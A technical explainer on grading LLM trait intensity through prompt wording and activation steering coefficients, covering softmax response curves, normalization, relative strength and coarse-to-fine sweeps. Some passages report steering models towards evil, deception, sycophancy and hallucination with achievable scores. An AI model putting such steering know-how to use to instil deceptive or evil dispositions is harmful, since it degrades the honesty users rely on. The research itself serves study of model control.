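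Their alternative has five levels, each with its own adjectives. They also break intensity down into how often the trait shows, how deeply the person feels it, how easily it is triggered, how much effort the person puts into it and how willingly they act on it. They found this approach more consistent and controllable than the ungraded description. Changing one trait also shifted related ones, so a request for more warmth may also increase friendliness.

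A prompt can also give the intensity as a number, such as "formality: 2/7" instead of "slightly formal". Numbers avoid confusion between near-synonyms because their order is obvious, and a program can fill them in from a slider. They can be enough when the output is itself a number. In Tabach's control runs, Claude Haiku reproduced every exact allocation it was asked for. With formality, the model still has to decide what a 2 sounds like. The prompt has to define at least the two ends and the midpoint, because "2/7" alone does not specify whether 1 or 7 is the formal end, whether the scale begins at 0 or 1, or whether the middle is neutral.

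Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, tested using numbers to set trait intensity in three open models with 8 to 25 billion parameters. Their prompts defined each Big Five trait and gave it a value out of 100. They raised one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, kept the other four at 50, and had the model complete personality questionnaires. The correlation between the requested value and the resulting score was mostly above 0.85.

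The description given with the number sometimes mattered. With a brief definition of openness, Llama 3 8B had a correlation of only 0.486 on one questionnaire. A description of the trait's narrower aspects, such as imagination and artistic interests, raised the correlation to 0.823. Using both gave 0.767, so more text was not always better. For their later dialogue experiments, Cho and Cheong switched to a scale of 10, which had reflected the requested intensity most accurately, and used the brief definitions for two of the three models.

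A number out of 100 can look more precise than the model is. These correlations measure how closely the scores follow a straight line overall, so they could be high even if 40 and 50 produced the same behaviour. As with words, the only way to tell whether two settings differ is to compare the texts they produce.

### Building and testing a verbal scale

The evidence suggests starting with a few clearly different levels and keeping only those that are distinguishable in a test. The example here is a formality scale for emails, with invented scores.

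The first step is to choose two or three adverbs from different classes, such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely", which are safer than a long list of similar ones like "slightly", "mildly" and "somewhat". The plain adjective can serve as another level, and an opposite adjective covers the other half of the scale. It is best to avoid "quite", because it has two meanings, and "moderately", unless a test shows that it produces the intended level.

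The next step is to anchor each level with either a description of what the text should do or a short example. A description works best if it names choices that a reader could check. The descriptions should all cover the same choices, so that they differ only in formality.

| Level | Phrase | Anchor | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | very informal | nickname, slang, contractions, incomplete sentences | 14 |
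| 2 | a bit informal | first name, no slang, contractions, complete sentences | 33 |
| 3 | a bit formal | "Dear" and first name, few contractions, complete sentences | 58 |
| 4 | formal | "Dear" and surname, no contractions, complete sentences | 62 |
| 5 | extremely formal | title and surname, no contractions, long sentences with ceremonial phrases | 85 |

Anchors can bring in unwanted content. In the posts that Serapio-García and colleagues collected, a persona with extremely low openness, which the prompt had described as "extremely socially conservative", expressed conservative political views. If the anchors are examples, they should all convey the same message at different levels of formality. Otherwise the model may copy differences in subject as well as style. Examples unrelated to the user's request also make copied phrases easier to spot.

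The next step is to test the scale on held-out prompts, which played no part in writing the anchors. Wording adjusted until it works for a dinner invitation may still fail for a complaint to a bank. The test should run every prompt at every level, so that each comparison is between two emails with the same purpose. It should also run each prompt with no mention of formality, to show the model's default. The judge should score each email without seeing the requested level, which could influence the score. If people will use the scale to edit drafts, the test should include both casual and formal drafts as starting points.

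The last step is to merge levels that do not differ. In the table, levels 3 and 4 are only 4 points apart. Suppose the test used 40 prompts. For each prompt, subtract the level 3 score from the level 4 score, which gives 40 differences with an average of 4. If their standard deviation is 16, the standard error of the average is

16 ÷ √40 ≈ 2.5

and a 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side, runs from roughly −1 to 9. The true difference could be zero.

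That alone doesn't justify merging the two levels, because a small test can miss a real difference. The designer also has to decide how large a step must be to matter. If users wouldn't care about a difference under 10 points, the levels can be merged, because the whole interval lies below 10. If the interval had run from −5 to 15, the designer would have needed to test more prompts. With thousands of prompts, a one-point difference can be statistically clear but still too small to be useful on a slider.

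Keeping "a bit formal" and dropping "formal" leaves four levels at 14, 33, 58 and 85. The gaps are 19, 25 and 27 points, somewhat more even than the 19, 29 and 23 from keeping "formal" instead. If two levels score in the wrong order by more than chance would explain, the designer can rewrite an anchor or remove one of the phrases. Any rewritten anchor needs another test on new prompts, because the old prompts influenced its wording.

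The finished scale is valid only for the model and the kind of text used in the test. Fixed lists of adverbs tend to miss their targets and transfer poorly between models, so the scale must be tested again when the model changes, even if the prompt stays the same. Adding a second trait also requires a new test, because the models lost a lot of control when one prompt set all five traits at once.

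## What a larger steering coefficient does to the output

A designer can test every phrase on a verbal scale but not every value of a steering coefficient, so it helps to predict the rough shape of the response curve. Much of that shape comes from the softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities. In the earlier example with two openings, "Hey" and "Dear", a larger coefficient always made the formal opening, "Dear", more likely. With three or more words to choose from, a formal word can become more likely and then less likely as the coefficient grows.

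### How one word can rise and then fall

Suppose a model's logits are weighted sums of the numbers in the activation, with fixed weights. Adding αv to the activation then adds α times a fixed amount, M(z), to the logit of each token z. Because e^(logit + αM) equals e^logit × e^(αM), steering multiplies each token's original probability p(z) by e^(αM(z)). Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again:

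new p(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) ÷ Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

The sum runs over every token z′ in the vocabulary.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive M(z) for a steering vector built by subtracting averages, in a model that has learned its training data exactly. In this case, M(z) is the average log-probability of token z after contexts that show the trait, minus its average after contexts that do not. A token with M = 2 is typically about 7.4 times (e²) as likely in contexts with the trait. For M = 1 the ratio is about 2.7, and for M = 0 the trait makes no difference.

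As an invented example, suppose the next word of an email is either strongly formal (M = 2), mildly formal (M = 1) or neutral (M = 0), with starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. At α = 2, multiplying each probability by e^(αM) gives 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.546, 0.09 × e² = 0.665 and 0.90 × 1 = 0.90. Dividing these by their total, 2.111, gives new probabilities of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43.

| α | Strongly formal | Mildly formal | Neutral | Both formal words |
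|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The mildly formal word gains at first because it takes probability from the neutral word. Later it loses more to the strongly formal word than it gains. At any coefficient, a token's probability changes at the rate

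p(z) × (M(z) − average M)

where the average weights each token's M by its current probability. That average starts at 0.11 and grows as formal words take over, reaching 0.83 at α = 2 and 1.46 at α = 3. It passes 1, the mild word's own value, at about α = 2.25. The mild word peaks there, at 0.32.

No coefficient can make the mild word more likely than that. This is a real limitation for someone who wants a slightly formal email, because the setting that brings in mildly formal words also brings in strongly formal ones. (M measures how well a word distinguishes formal contexts from others, which may not match how formal the word sounds to a reader.)

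The combined probability of the two formal words never falls as α increases. Between α = 3 and α = 5 it rises only from 0.87 to 1.00, but the probability of the strongly formal word rises from 0.60 to 0.94. A measure that checks only whether formal words are present would show saturation in this range, even though the wording is still becoming more formal.

### What the theory predicts in general

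Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) prove that similar patterns hold for any number of tokens in a much simplified setting. They divide the vocabulary into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, and assume that each context contains tokens from only one group. A token has one probability after contexts from its own group and a lower one after all others. The model has no layers above the steered activation, so a single matrix turns the activation into logits. They also assume that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that an abstract concept rarely matches a fixed set of words.

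Under these assumptions, every token that belongs to the trait has a positive M, and every other token has an M of zero or less. As α grows, tokens with the highest M become steadily more likely, and tokens with the lowest M become steadily less likely. The probability of every other token rises to a single peak and then falls. Tokens outside the trait peak at lower coefficients than trait tokens, so they are already becoming less likely while trait tokens are still becoming more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this may create a "sweet spot", where the model favours words that fit the trait but does not yet put nearly all its probability on a few of them.

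The positions of the peaks depend on the prompt. If an email to a bank starts with probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 for the same three words, the mildly formal word peaks at about α = 0.9 instead of 2.25, because a smaller boost is enough for the strongly formal word to overtake it.

For the trait as a whole, the theory predicts an S-shaped curve. If F is the total probability of the trait's tokens, it changes at the rate

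F × (1 − F) × (average M of trait tokens − average M of other tokens)

The product F × (1 − F) is close to 0 when F is near 0 or 1, and largest when F is 0.5. This makes the curve flat at the ends and steep in the middle. The difference in brackets is always positive, so the curve never turns down.

However, the difference in brackets can change. In the example, it grows from 1.1 to almost 2 as the strongly formal word replaces the mild one, so the curve doesn't exactly match the standard S-curve. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that the theorem gives the standard shape (a hyperbolic tangent) only after a stretching of the horizontal axis that depends on the context. The theorem guarantees a steady rise with a limit on its speed, but the curve's position and steepness can differ between prompts.

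Steering can also change traits other than the one it targets. If a trait's tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest M, their total probability falls towards zero as α becomes very large in either the positive or negative direction. An earlier analysis predicted that unrelated traits would stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this prediction may hold in practice for traits whose directions are nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, but fail for traits that overlap with it.

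#### The cost to prediction

The theory also covers how well the steered model predicts ordinary text. The measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the tokens that really came next, so lower is better. For small coefficients, steering raises it by approximately

½ × variance of M × α²

where the variance is taken over the model's possible next tokens and averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone, because a perfectly trained model is already at its lowest cross-entropy, and a curve is level at its lowest point.

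In the three-word example, the variance is 0.118. The formula gives an increase of 0.015 at α = 0.5, close to the exact value of 0.018. At α = 2 it gives 0.24, less than half the exact value of 0.53. The increase is therefore small when the coefficient is small, but it soon grows faster than the square of the coefficient.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall performance, which is true when performance is measured by cross-entropy. A rise in cross-entropy shows that the model has moved away from ordinary text, but we need other evidence to show that its writing has become worse. For example, a model steered to write formally will predict casual text less well even if its own sentences are excellent.

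### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. They used a one-layer GPT, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, and one model each from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They tested twelve concepts, including character traits such as joy, sycophancy and impoliteness, and topics such as mathematics and medicine.

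The vectors were built by subtraction. For one side, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts as if it were the concept itself. The other side used either 500 texts that expressed the opposite concept or 500 that the model under test produced from an empty prompt. Vectors built from only ten texts on each side gave the same general patterns.

The predictions for individual tokens matched the results well. The researchers took the eight most likely tokens at α = 200, a very high setting, and tracked their probabilities from α = 0. As α increased, most of the probabilities rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. The top tokens usually fitted the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "brilliant" and "impeccable" for sycophancy. This match was weaker when the researchers steered an early layer.

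When the researchers steered the final layer, the tokens that became most likely at high coefficients were generally those with extreme values of M. This was generally not true when they steered middle layers, presumably because later layers transform the added vector before it reaches the logits. The rise and fall still appears at middle layers, even though the simple formula does not identify which tokens become most likely there.

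The S-shaped curve had more exceptions. The researchers sampled 32 completions for 12 prompts at each strength and asked a judge whether the concept was present. In the appendix, they call the prediction only partially verified, though "more often true than false". Steering early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 behaved less consistently than other models, and "lying" gave messier results than easier concepts such as joy. With some concepts and layers, a dash or a full stop became the most likely token, and the text degenerated into punctuation.

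In one exception, increasing the coefficient for steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil made the share of texts that the judge marked as evil rise, dip and rise again. The early rise came from the judge wrongly marking texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which are only loosely related to evil. A stricter judge prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed much of this early rise.

The scoring rule also favoured a curve that stays high, because the judge was told to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a text that made no sense. Measures that depend on usable output can fall again at larger coefficients. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the effect on two of five traits grew and then collapsed. At small coefficients, a small sample can make the curve look flatter than it is. The probability of formal words may have doubled,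 but if they are still very rare, few will appear in the sample.

On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy formed a U shape around α = 0 in all the models, as predicted. Steering towards evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which is better evidence of real damage than the rise in cross-entropy. But at large coefficients cross-entropy stopped rising, which cannot happen in the simplified model. In the three-word example, the increase reaches 4.9 at α = 5 and then grows without limit, by about 1.9 for each further unit.

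### Why the effect levels off

An S-curve flattens partly because no probability can exceed 1. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), are 0 when p is 0.5 and have no upper limit. In the example, the log-odds of a formal word rise from −2.2 at α = 0 to 0.3 at α = 2 and 5.6 at α = 5, and they would keep rising by nearly 2 for each further unit of α.

In real models, log-odds level off too. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using pairs of answers to the same query, one showing a trait and the other its opposite. As the coefficient increased, the log-odds of the first answer against the second rose almost linearly, then bent and flattened. The paper also tracked the combined probability of the two answers, as a sign of whether the model could still produce a valid response. This probability was highest near a coefficient of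 zero and fell as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction.

#### How normalization limits the push

One cause is normalization. A typical transformer layer first divides an activation by its length (its norm) and applies some fixed scaling, so what the layer computes depends on the activation's direction and hardly at all on its length. The model normalizes the activation again just before computing its logits.

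Suppose an activation has a length of 60, and the steering vector v is perpendicular to it. The table shows what happens when αv has a length of 20, 60 or 600. The last two columns show the parts of the result along the steering vector and along the original activation, after the result is shrunk back to a length of 60.

| Length of αv | Length of the sum | Angle turned | Part along the steering vector | Part along the original activation |
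|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63 | 18° | 19 | 57 |
| 60 | 85 | 45° | 42 | 42 |
| 600 | 603 | 84° | 60 | 6 |

After normalization, the first 20 units of added length contribute 19 units along the steering vector. Going from 60 to 600 contributes only 18 more, while the part that carries information about the prompt shrinks from 42 to 6. The activation can never turn a full 90 degrees, and the part along the steering vector can never exceed 60.

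Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the logits of a standard transformer approach fixed values that depend only on v. Each layer above the steered one adds its output to the residual stream, but that output stays bounded because the layer's input is normalized. Eventually αv becomes much larger than the original activation and everything that later layers add, so only the direction of v remains after the final normalization.

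At that point the prompt no longer affects the output, so a request for a dinner invitation and a question about tax would give the same probabilities for the next word. Cross-entropy plateaus because the model cannot get any worse at predicting text once these probabilities stop changing. Clamping a feature can also make a model return to one subject whatever the user asks.

#### Leaving the familiar region

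Xu and colleagues offer another explanation. They assume that a model's activations normally stay in or near a limited region, and that the later layers have learned to process activations from that region only. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, so a large enough coefficient takes it out of the region. Their equation multiplies the trait's effect by a factor that shrinks with distance from the region. The trait's log-odds rise linearly with the coefficient while this factor is close to 1, and the curve bends as the factor falls.

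The fitted curves match the measurements closely, with R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings. But the curve for the trait has nine adjustable numbers, so it could fit many smooth shapes. The close fit is therefore stronger evidence for the described shape of the response than for the proposed explanation of its cause.

The two explanations are compatible. Normalization explains why the effect of a larger coefficient must eventually level off, regardless of which activations are familiar to the model. Unfamiliar activations plausibly explain something normalization does not, which is why text often breaks down well before the prompt has lost its influence.

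### Setting the angle and the length separately

If layers respond mainly to direction, an angle may describe the strength of steering better than α does. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tests this on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It compares six steering methods on four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, always steering at a layer three quarters of the way through the model.

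In the first experiment, simple classifiers called probes were trained to recognise each concept from the activations, and removing all differences in length barely changed their accuracy. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.5% with the original activations and 92.4% with activations of equal length. A probe given only the length scored 53.4%, little better than guessing. The other models and datasets gave similar results, so these concepts seem to be encoded in the direction of the activation.

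To describe direction, they use the cosine of the angle between the activation and the steering vector. It is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. With a steering vector of length 1, the coefficient that moves an activation from a cosine of c to a cosine of γ is

α = r × (γ√(1 − c²) ÷ √(1 − γ²) − c)

where r is the activation's length. Suppose the goal is an angle of 45 degrees. An activation of length 60 that starts out perpendicular needs α = 60, as in the previous table. One that already leans towards the trait, with c = 0.3, needs only 39, and one that leans away, with c = −0.3, needs 75. A perpendicular activation of length 90 needs 90.

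A fixed coefficient therefore turns the activations of different tokens by different angles, even within one email. The size of this effect depends on the model. For generated tokens, the standard deviation of the activation's length was 11% to 16% of its average in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, and 21% in Gemma.

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether activation length matters. Shrinking each activation back to its original length after the usual steering barely changed the model's behaviour. This fits the geometry, since later layers discard most of the extra length. Length mattered much more when they moved every token to the same cosine. The table shows the change in the target behaviour, in percentage points, and the perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

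| Target cosine | Change in behaviour, original length | Perplexity, original length | Change in behaviour, 20% longer | Perplexity, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.59 | 1.10× | +0.84 | 1.12× |
| 0.3 | +6.03 | 1.71× | +6.02 | 1.69× |
| 0.5 | +6.72 | 7.98× | +7.33 | 6.21× |
| 0.7 | +3.45 | 151.8× | +4.83 | 83.5× |

At a cosine of 0.7, making the activations 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and changed the behaviour by little more than a percentage point. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that steering needs two settings, an angle to control the concept and a length to keep the text stable. They suggest that a longer activation has more room for information about the context, but they did not test this. Alternatively, later layers' additions may make up a smaller share of a longer activation, which would change the result even after normalization.

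The benefit appears mainly where steering has already done great damage. A model with 84 times its normal perplexity is unlikely to be much more useful than one with 152 times. The upper rows matter more to someone designing a slider. Most of the gain in behaviour arrives by a cosine of 0.3. Raising the cosine to 0.5 adds less than a point at the original length, while perplexity more than quadruples, and at 0.7 the behaviour weakens. Setting an angle steers tokens more consistently than setting a coefficient, but the effect still saturates and can overshoot.

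The study used one layer per model and one way of building vectors, and tried only four lengths. It gives no rule for choosing the best length for a new model or task.

### Is an S-curve a smooth control?

An S-curve is monotonic, but equal increases in α change the output by different amounts. In the three-word example, formal words gain 31 percentage points between α = 1 and α = 2, but only 13 between α = 3 and α = 5.

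A slider can handle the steep middle by using smaller increments there. The coefficients that produce a formal word 25%, 50% and 75% of the time are 0.95, 1.79 and 2.53, which are roughly evenly spaced. The flat ends are harder to handle, because large changes in the coefficient have effects too small to measure reliably. Going from 90% to 99% requires raising the coefficient from 3.19 to 4.50, and in a real model that increase may make the output less coherent.

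Measurements on a real model show a similar curve. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements and recorded the probability of the answer that matched a persona such as narcissism. The probability changed almost linearly for coefficients between −1 and 1, and more slowly beyond that range. This pattern held only for coefficients within ±3 for three of the personas and within ±1.5 for the other two.

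The prompt also included up to 128 example answers. The examples and the steering added separately to the log-odds, so more examples moved the S-curve to the left. An equation based on this rule predicted the model's average behaviour at coefficients left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. Near the middle of the curve, a small change in either the coefficient or the number of examples could switch the model from mostly rejecting a persona to mostly adopting it.

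The same shift can make a slider that works well on one prompt work poorly on another. In the three-word example, α = 1.79 gives formal words half the time. In the email to a bank, where formal words appear 40% of the time without steering, the same coefficient gives them 90% of the time, so moving the slider further up would have almost no effect.

Even on one prompt, an average of 50% could hide a split between very formal emails and informal ones. This is a risk with steering because each word the model writes becomes context for the next, so an email that happens to open formally may become more formal as it goes on. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cannot tell from their tests how often this happens, because their judge gave only yes-or-no answers, but they plan to use continuous scores in future work.

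A straight line may also be the wrong path between two levels. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared ordinary steering, which follows a straight line, with steering along a curve fitted to the model's own activations. The tasks were simple sums over ordered concepts, such as finding the day four days after Monday. Steering along the curve moved the answers smoothly from one concept to the next, while steering along the straight line produced output patterns far from the model's natural ones. A straight line may work better for formality, since degrees of formality don't form a cycle as days of the week do. But if "slightly formal" lies off the line between "casual" and "very formal", no value of α will reach it exactly.

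## Choosing the range of coefficients to use

Theory predicts the general shape of a response curve, but the coefficients at which the trait rises and the text stops making sense depend on the vector, the layer and the model, so researchers have to find them by experiment. They usually first collect contrasting examples, then extract the vector, choose a layer and token positions, express the coefficient α relative to the typical length of an activation vector, and try a few widely spaced values. They then set a minimum coherence score and test the values that meet it in smaller steps.

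### Building the vector

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used five prompts that elicit a trait and five that elicit its opposite or neutral behaviour. They paired each prompt with 20 questions, giving 200 examples per trait. The method follows *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which automated the extraction of vectors for character traits.

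The two sets of examples should differ only in the trait. If the answer that shows the trait is always option (A), the vector will partly represent the letter A, so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised the letters in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. Some examples should also be held back when building the vector. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) divided the examples of each behaviour into one set for building the vector, one for choosing the settings and one for a final test.

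The choice of tokens from which to take the activations also matters. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, which gave each character a score and a self-description for every trait. The model then answered ten questions in keeping with each description, and a linear regression found the direction in its activations that best predicted the score. Vectors from activations averaged over the prompt steered most reliably, while those from activations averaged over the answer gave more gradual but less reliable changes. Vectors from the prompt's last token cleanly separated adjectives that fit a trait from those that don't but failed to steer reliably, so a direction that detects a trait well may be a poor one for controlling it.

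Subtracting averages is the standard way to build a vector, but it doesn't always work best. *Steer Like the LLM* compared several kinds of fixed vector on the *Persona Vectors* traits, measuring the trait score at a coherence of 80. On Llama-3.1-8B, subtraction scored 49.8 and the other vectors scored about 88 or 89. On Qwen2.5-7B, subtraction scored slightly higher than the others, with 74.8 against 69.5 to 73.5.

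A quick check before any sweep is whether the activation differences between contrasting pairs point in similar directions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 multiple-choice datasets and found steering more reliable when they did, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045), but they measured only the average size of the difference, which can be large even when the examples are widely scattered.

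### Choosing a layer and token positions

Raj tests every layer at α = −1 and α = +1 and finds the one where the results differ most. He then tries nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at that layer and the four layers on either side of it, and picks the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. In three models with 32 layers, the chosen layers were 35% to 52% of the way up, depending on the behaviour. In Qwen2.5 7B, they were 63% to 70% of the way up.

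The best layer also depends on what the vector represents. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris. The best layer was about 80% of the way up in every model size they compared.

Studies also differ in which tokens they steer. Raj adds the vector at every token of the answer, Tan and colleagues only at the last token, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues at every token of the prompt. A coefficient tuned for one of these choices may be much too strong or too weak for another.

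### Why a raw coefficient does not carry over

The effect of α depends on how long the added vector is compared with the activation it changes. Raj measures this with a relative strength, η:

η = |α| × length of v ÷ typical length of an activation at that layer

Suppose a steering vector has a length of 5 and the activations have a typical length of 50. Then α = 2 gives η = 0.2, meaning the added vector is one fifth as long as a typical activation. In a second model, where the vector has a length of 8 and the activations have a typical length of 400, α = 2 gives only η = 0.04, and η = 0.2 requires α = 10.

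Real differences can be just as large. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used coefficients of 40 to 60 on a Qwen model compressed to four bits per parameter. The compression had increased the typical activation length from about 50 to about 430, so these coefficients were 9% to 14% of that length. The upper end matches a coefficient of about 7 in an uncompressed model of the same architecture.

In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), steering required coefficients of 8 to 14 for Llama and 200 to 1,200 for Gemma. The paper attributes this gap mainly to a difference in length between the two models' vectors. But its formula already divides each vector by its length, so a more likely cause is that Gemma's activations are longer.

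Coefficients also do not carry over between layers of the same model. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that the norm of activations grows exponentially with depth in every model it tested, so the same coefficient can have a strong effect at an early layer and a weak one at a late layer.

Ignoring these differences can produce false findings. When Wu and colleagues used the same raw coefficient for every model, steering became steadily more effective as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's, with no clear relation to model size. Once they scaled the vectors to the activations and used a separate set of concepts to choose the layer and strength, the trend was no longer statistically significant.

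The limit of ±0.4 in the Big Five study is much smaller than these numbers, but the two aren't directly comparable. The study's program adds a vector at every layer, so the additions accumulate in the residual stream. The vectors also come from a regression, and the length of a regression's weights does not measure how far apart high and low scorers are.

Even a relative coefficient needs a stated unit. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59 and the activations 244 to 391. If α = 1 meant "one activation length" instead of "one steering vector", the added vector would be about seven times longer. The paper rejected that unit because a vector of that length was expected to produce degenerate text. The unit is usable with smaller coefficients. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sweeps from 0 to 1 activation lengths in steps of 0.1.

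The typical length should come from the tokens the program will steer. Aparin and Gaintseva found that lengths vary strongly with position in the prompt, especially at the first token in Llama and Qwen, but stay nearly constant over generated tokens in most instruction-tuned models. One average per layer is usually good enough. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), the standard deviation of the length was at most 8.5% of the mean in the later layers of its four main models, and at most 14.6% across eight models.

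Relative strength is a good starting point for a new model, but it does not guarantee the same behaviour, so the researcher still has to run a sweep.

### Sweeping coarsely, then finely

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest searching in two steps. The first is to find the largest coefficient that can be used before the model clearly degenerates, for example by putting nearly all its probability on a few tokens or giving the same output whatever the prompt. The second is to search below that limit for the coefficient that brings out the trait most strongly with an acceptable loss of quality.

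Here is a hypothetical sweep for formality, using the first model above, where α is ten times η. The researcher doubles the strength at each coarse step and requires a mean coherence of at least 75.

| Sweep | η | α | Formality | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0 | 0 | 20 | 92 |
| Coarse | 0.10 | 1 | 31 | 91 |
| Coarse | 0.20 | 2 | 52 | 86 |
| Coarse | 0.40 | 4 | 71 | 58 |
| Coarse | 0.80 | 8 | 24 | 9 |
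| Fine | 0.24 | 2.4 | 60 | 82 |
| Fine | 0.28 | 2.8 | 66 | 77 |
| Fine | 0.32 | 3.2 | 69 | 71 |

In the coarse sweep, coherence falls below the floor somewhere between α = 2 and α = 4. The fine sweep narrows this to between 2.8 and 3.2, so the usable range for positive steering is from 0 to about 2.8. Choosing the coefficient by formality score alone would give α = 4, which has the highest score (71) but is outside this range and produces rambling emails.

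#### How much of a trait fits under the floor

Jin and colleagues ran such a sweep with the traits, questions and scoring prompts from *Persona Vectors*. They added ordinary steering vectors at coefficients from 0 to 6 in steps of 0.5 and generated ten answers to each of 20 questions. The table shows the highest mean trait score among settings with a mean coherence of at least 75, a minimum they took from *Persona Vectors*.

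| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 4.7 | 3.3 | 21.2 |
| Impolite | 1.4 | 29.5 | 52.9 |
| Apathetic | 24.7 | 62.3 | 11.3 |
| Humorous | 34.9 | 69.8 | 73.2 |
| Sycophantic | 63.6 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| Hallucinating | 57.3 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| Optimistic | 92.7 | 97.7 | 87.7 |

On Qwen, usable coefficients can raise the hallucination score almost to the top of the scale but the evil score only slightly above the bottom, so no coefficient in this sweep would make Qwen moderately evil and still readable. A high peak score does not guarantee a wide range. Llama and Qwen both peak above 90 for optimism, but they already score above 60 without steering, which leaves little room for different levels.

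Llama's low scores may be partly due to the choice of layer. Jin and colleagues steered layer 20 in every model, whereas Raj chose layers 12 to 16 after a search on the same Llama model.

Coherence measured on one set of questions may not hold on another. Jin and colleagues chose settings for their trained controller using ten questions. On ten new questions, coherence stayed above 75 for one of three traits on Llama, two on Qwen and all three on Gemma. A researcher who needs a coherence of 75 on new questions should probably aim for 80 when choosing settings.

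The limit can also change as a model is trained. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* steered successive versions of Apertus-8B towards evil. A coefficient of 0.5 worked on later versions but made the early ones incoherent, so the study used 0.2 for those.

#### Damage that a coherence score misses

Steering can reduce a model's knowledge even when its writing stays clear. Raj therefore limits how far scores may fall on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and picks the coefficient that changes the behaviour most within that limit. Raj did this for seven behaviours in four models, both strengthening and weakening each behaviour, for 56 cases in total.

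With a limit of one percentage point on lost accuracy, 32 of the 56 cases allowed no steering. Of the other 24, only nine still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did, and a limit of five points added only three more. The loss of accuracy was the main obstacle. The effect on behaviour was almost the same on new questions, with an average gain in probability of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used for selection. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the gain came from the steering vector's direction and not merely from disturbing the model.

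The limit protected only the skills that the three tests cover. At the three-point setting, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. If a steered model has to calculate, the sweep should include a calculation test.

### Fifty behaviours at coefficients from 1 to 20

Bas and Novak tested an unusually wide range of behaviours and strengths. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours: personas such as pirates and vegans, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, formatting habits, and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the trait, its coherence, and its relevance to the question.

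As the coefficient rose from 1 to 20, the trait score typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest coefficients. A few traits, mostly formatting habits, kept improving with stronger steering. Steering toward public figures worked worst, and the quality of the output broke down at relatively low coefficients.

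Bas and Novak also compared steering with a prompt that told the same model whom or what to be. These are the average trait scores they report:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but cannot supply knowledge. A vector may make a model sound more anxious, but it does not give the model the facts of Marie Curie's life. This explanation is plausible for public figures, but it is less clear why a pirate persona, which mainly requires vocabulary, should be so much harder to produce than a personality trait.

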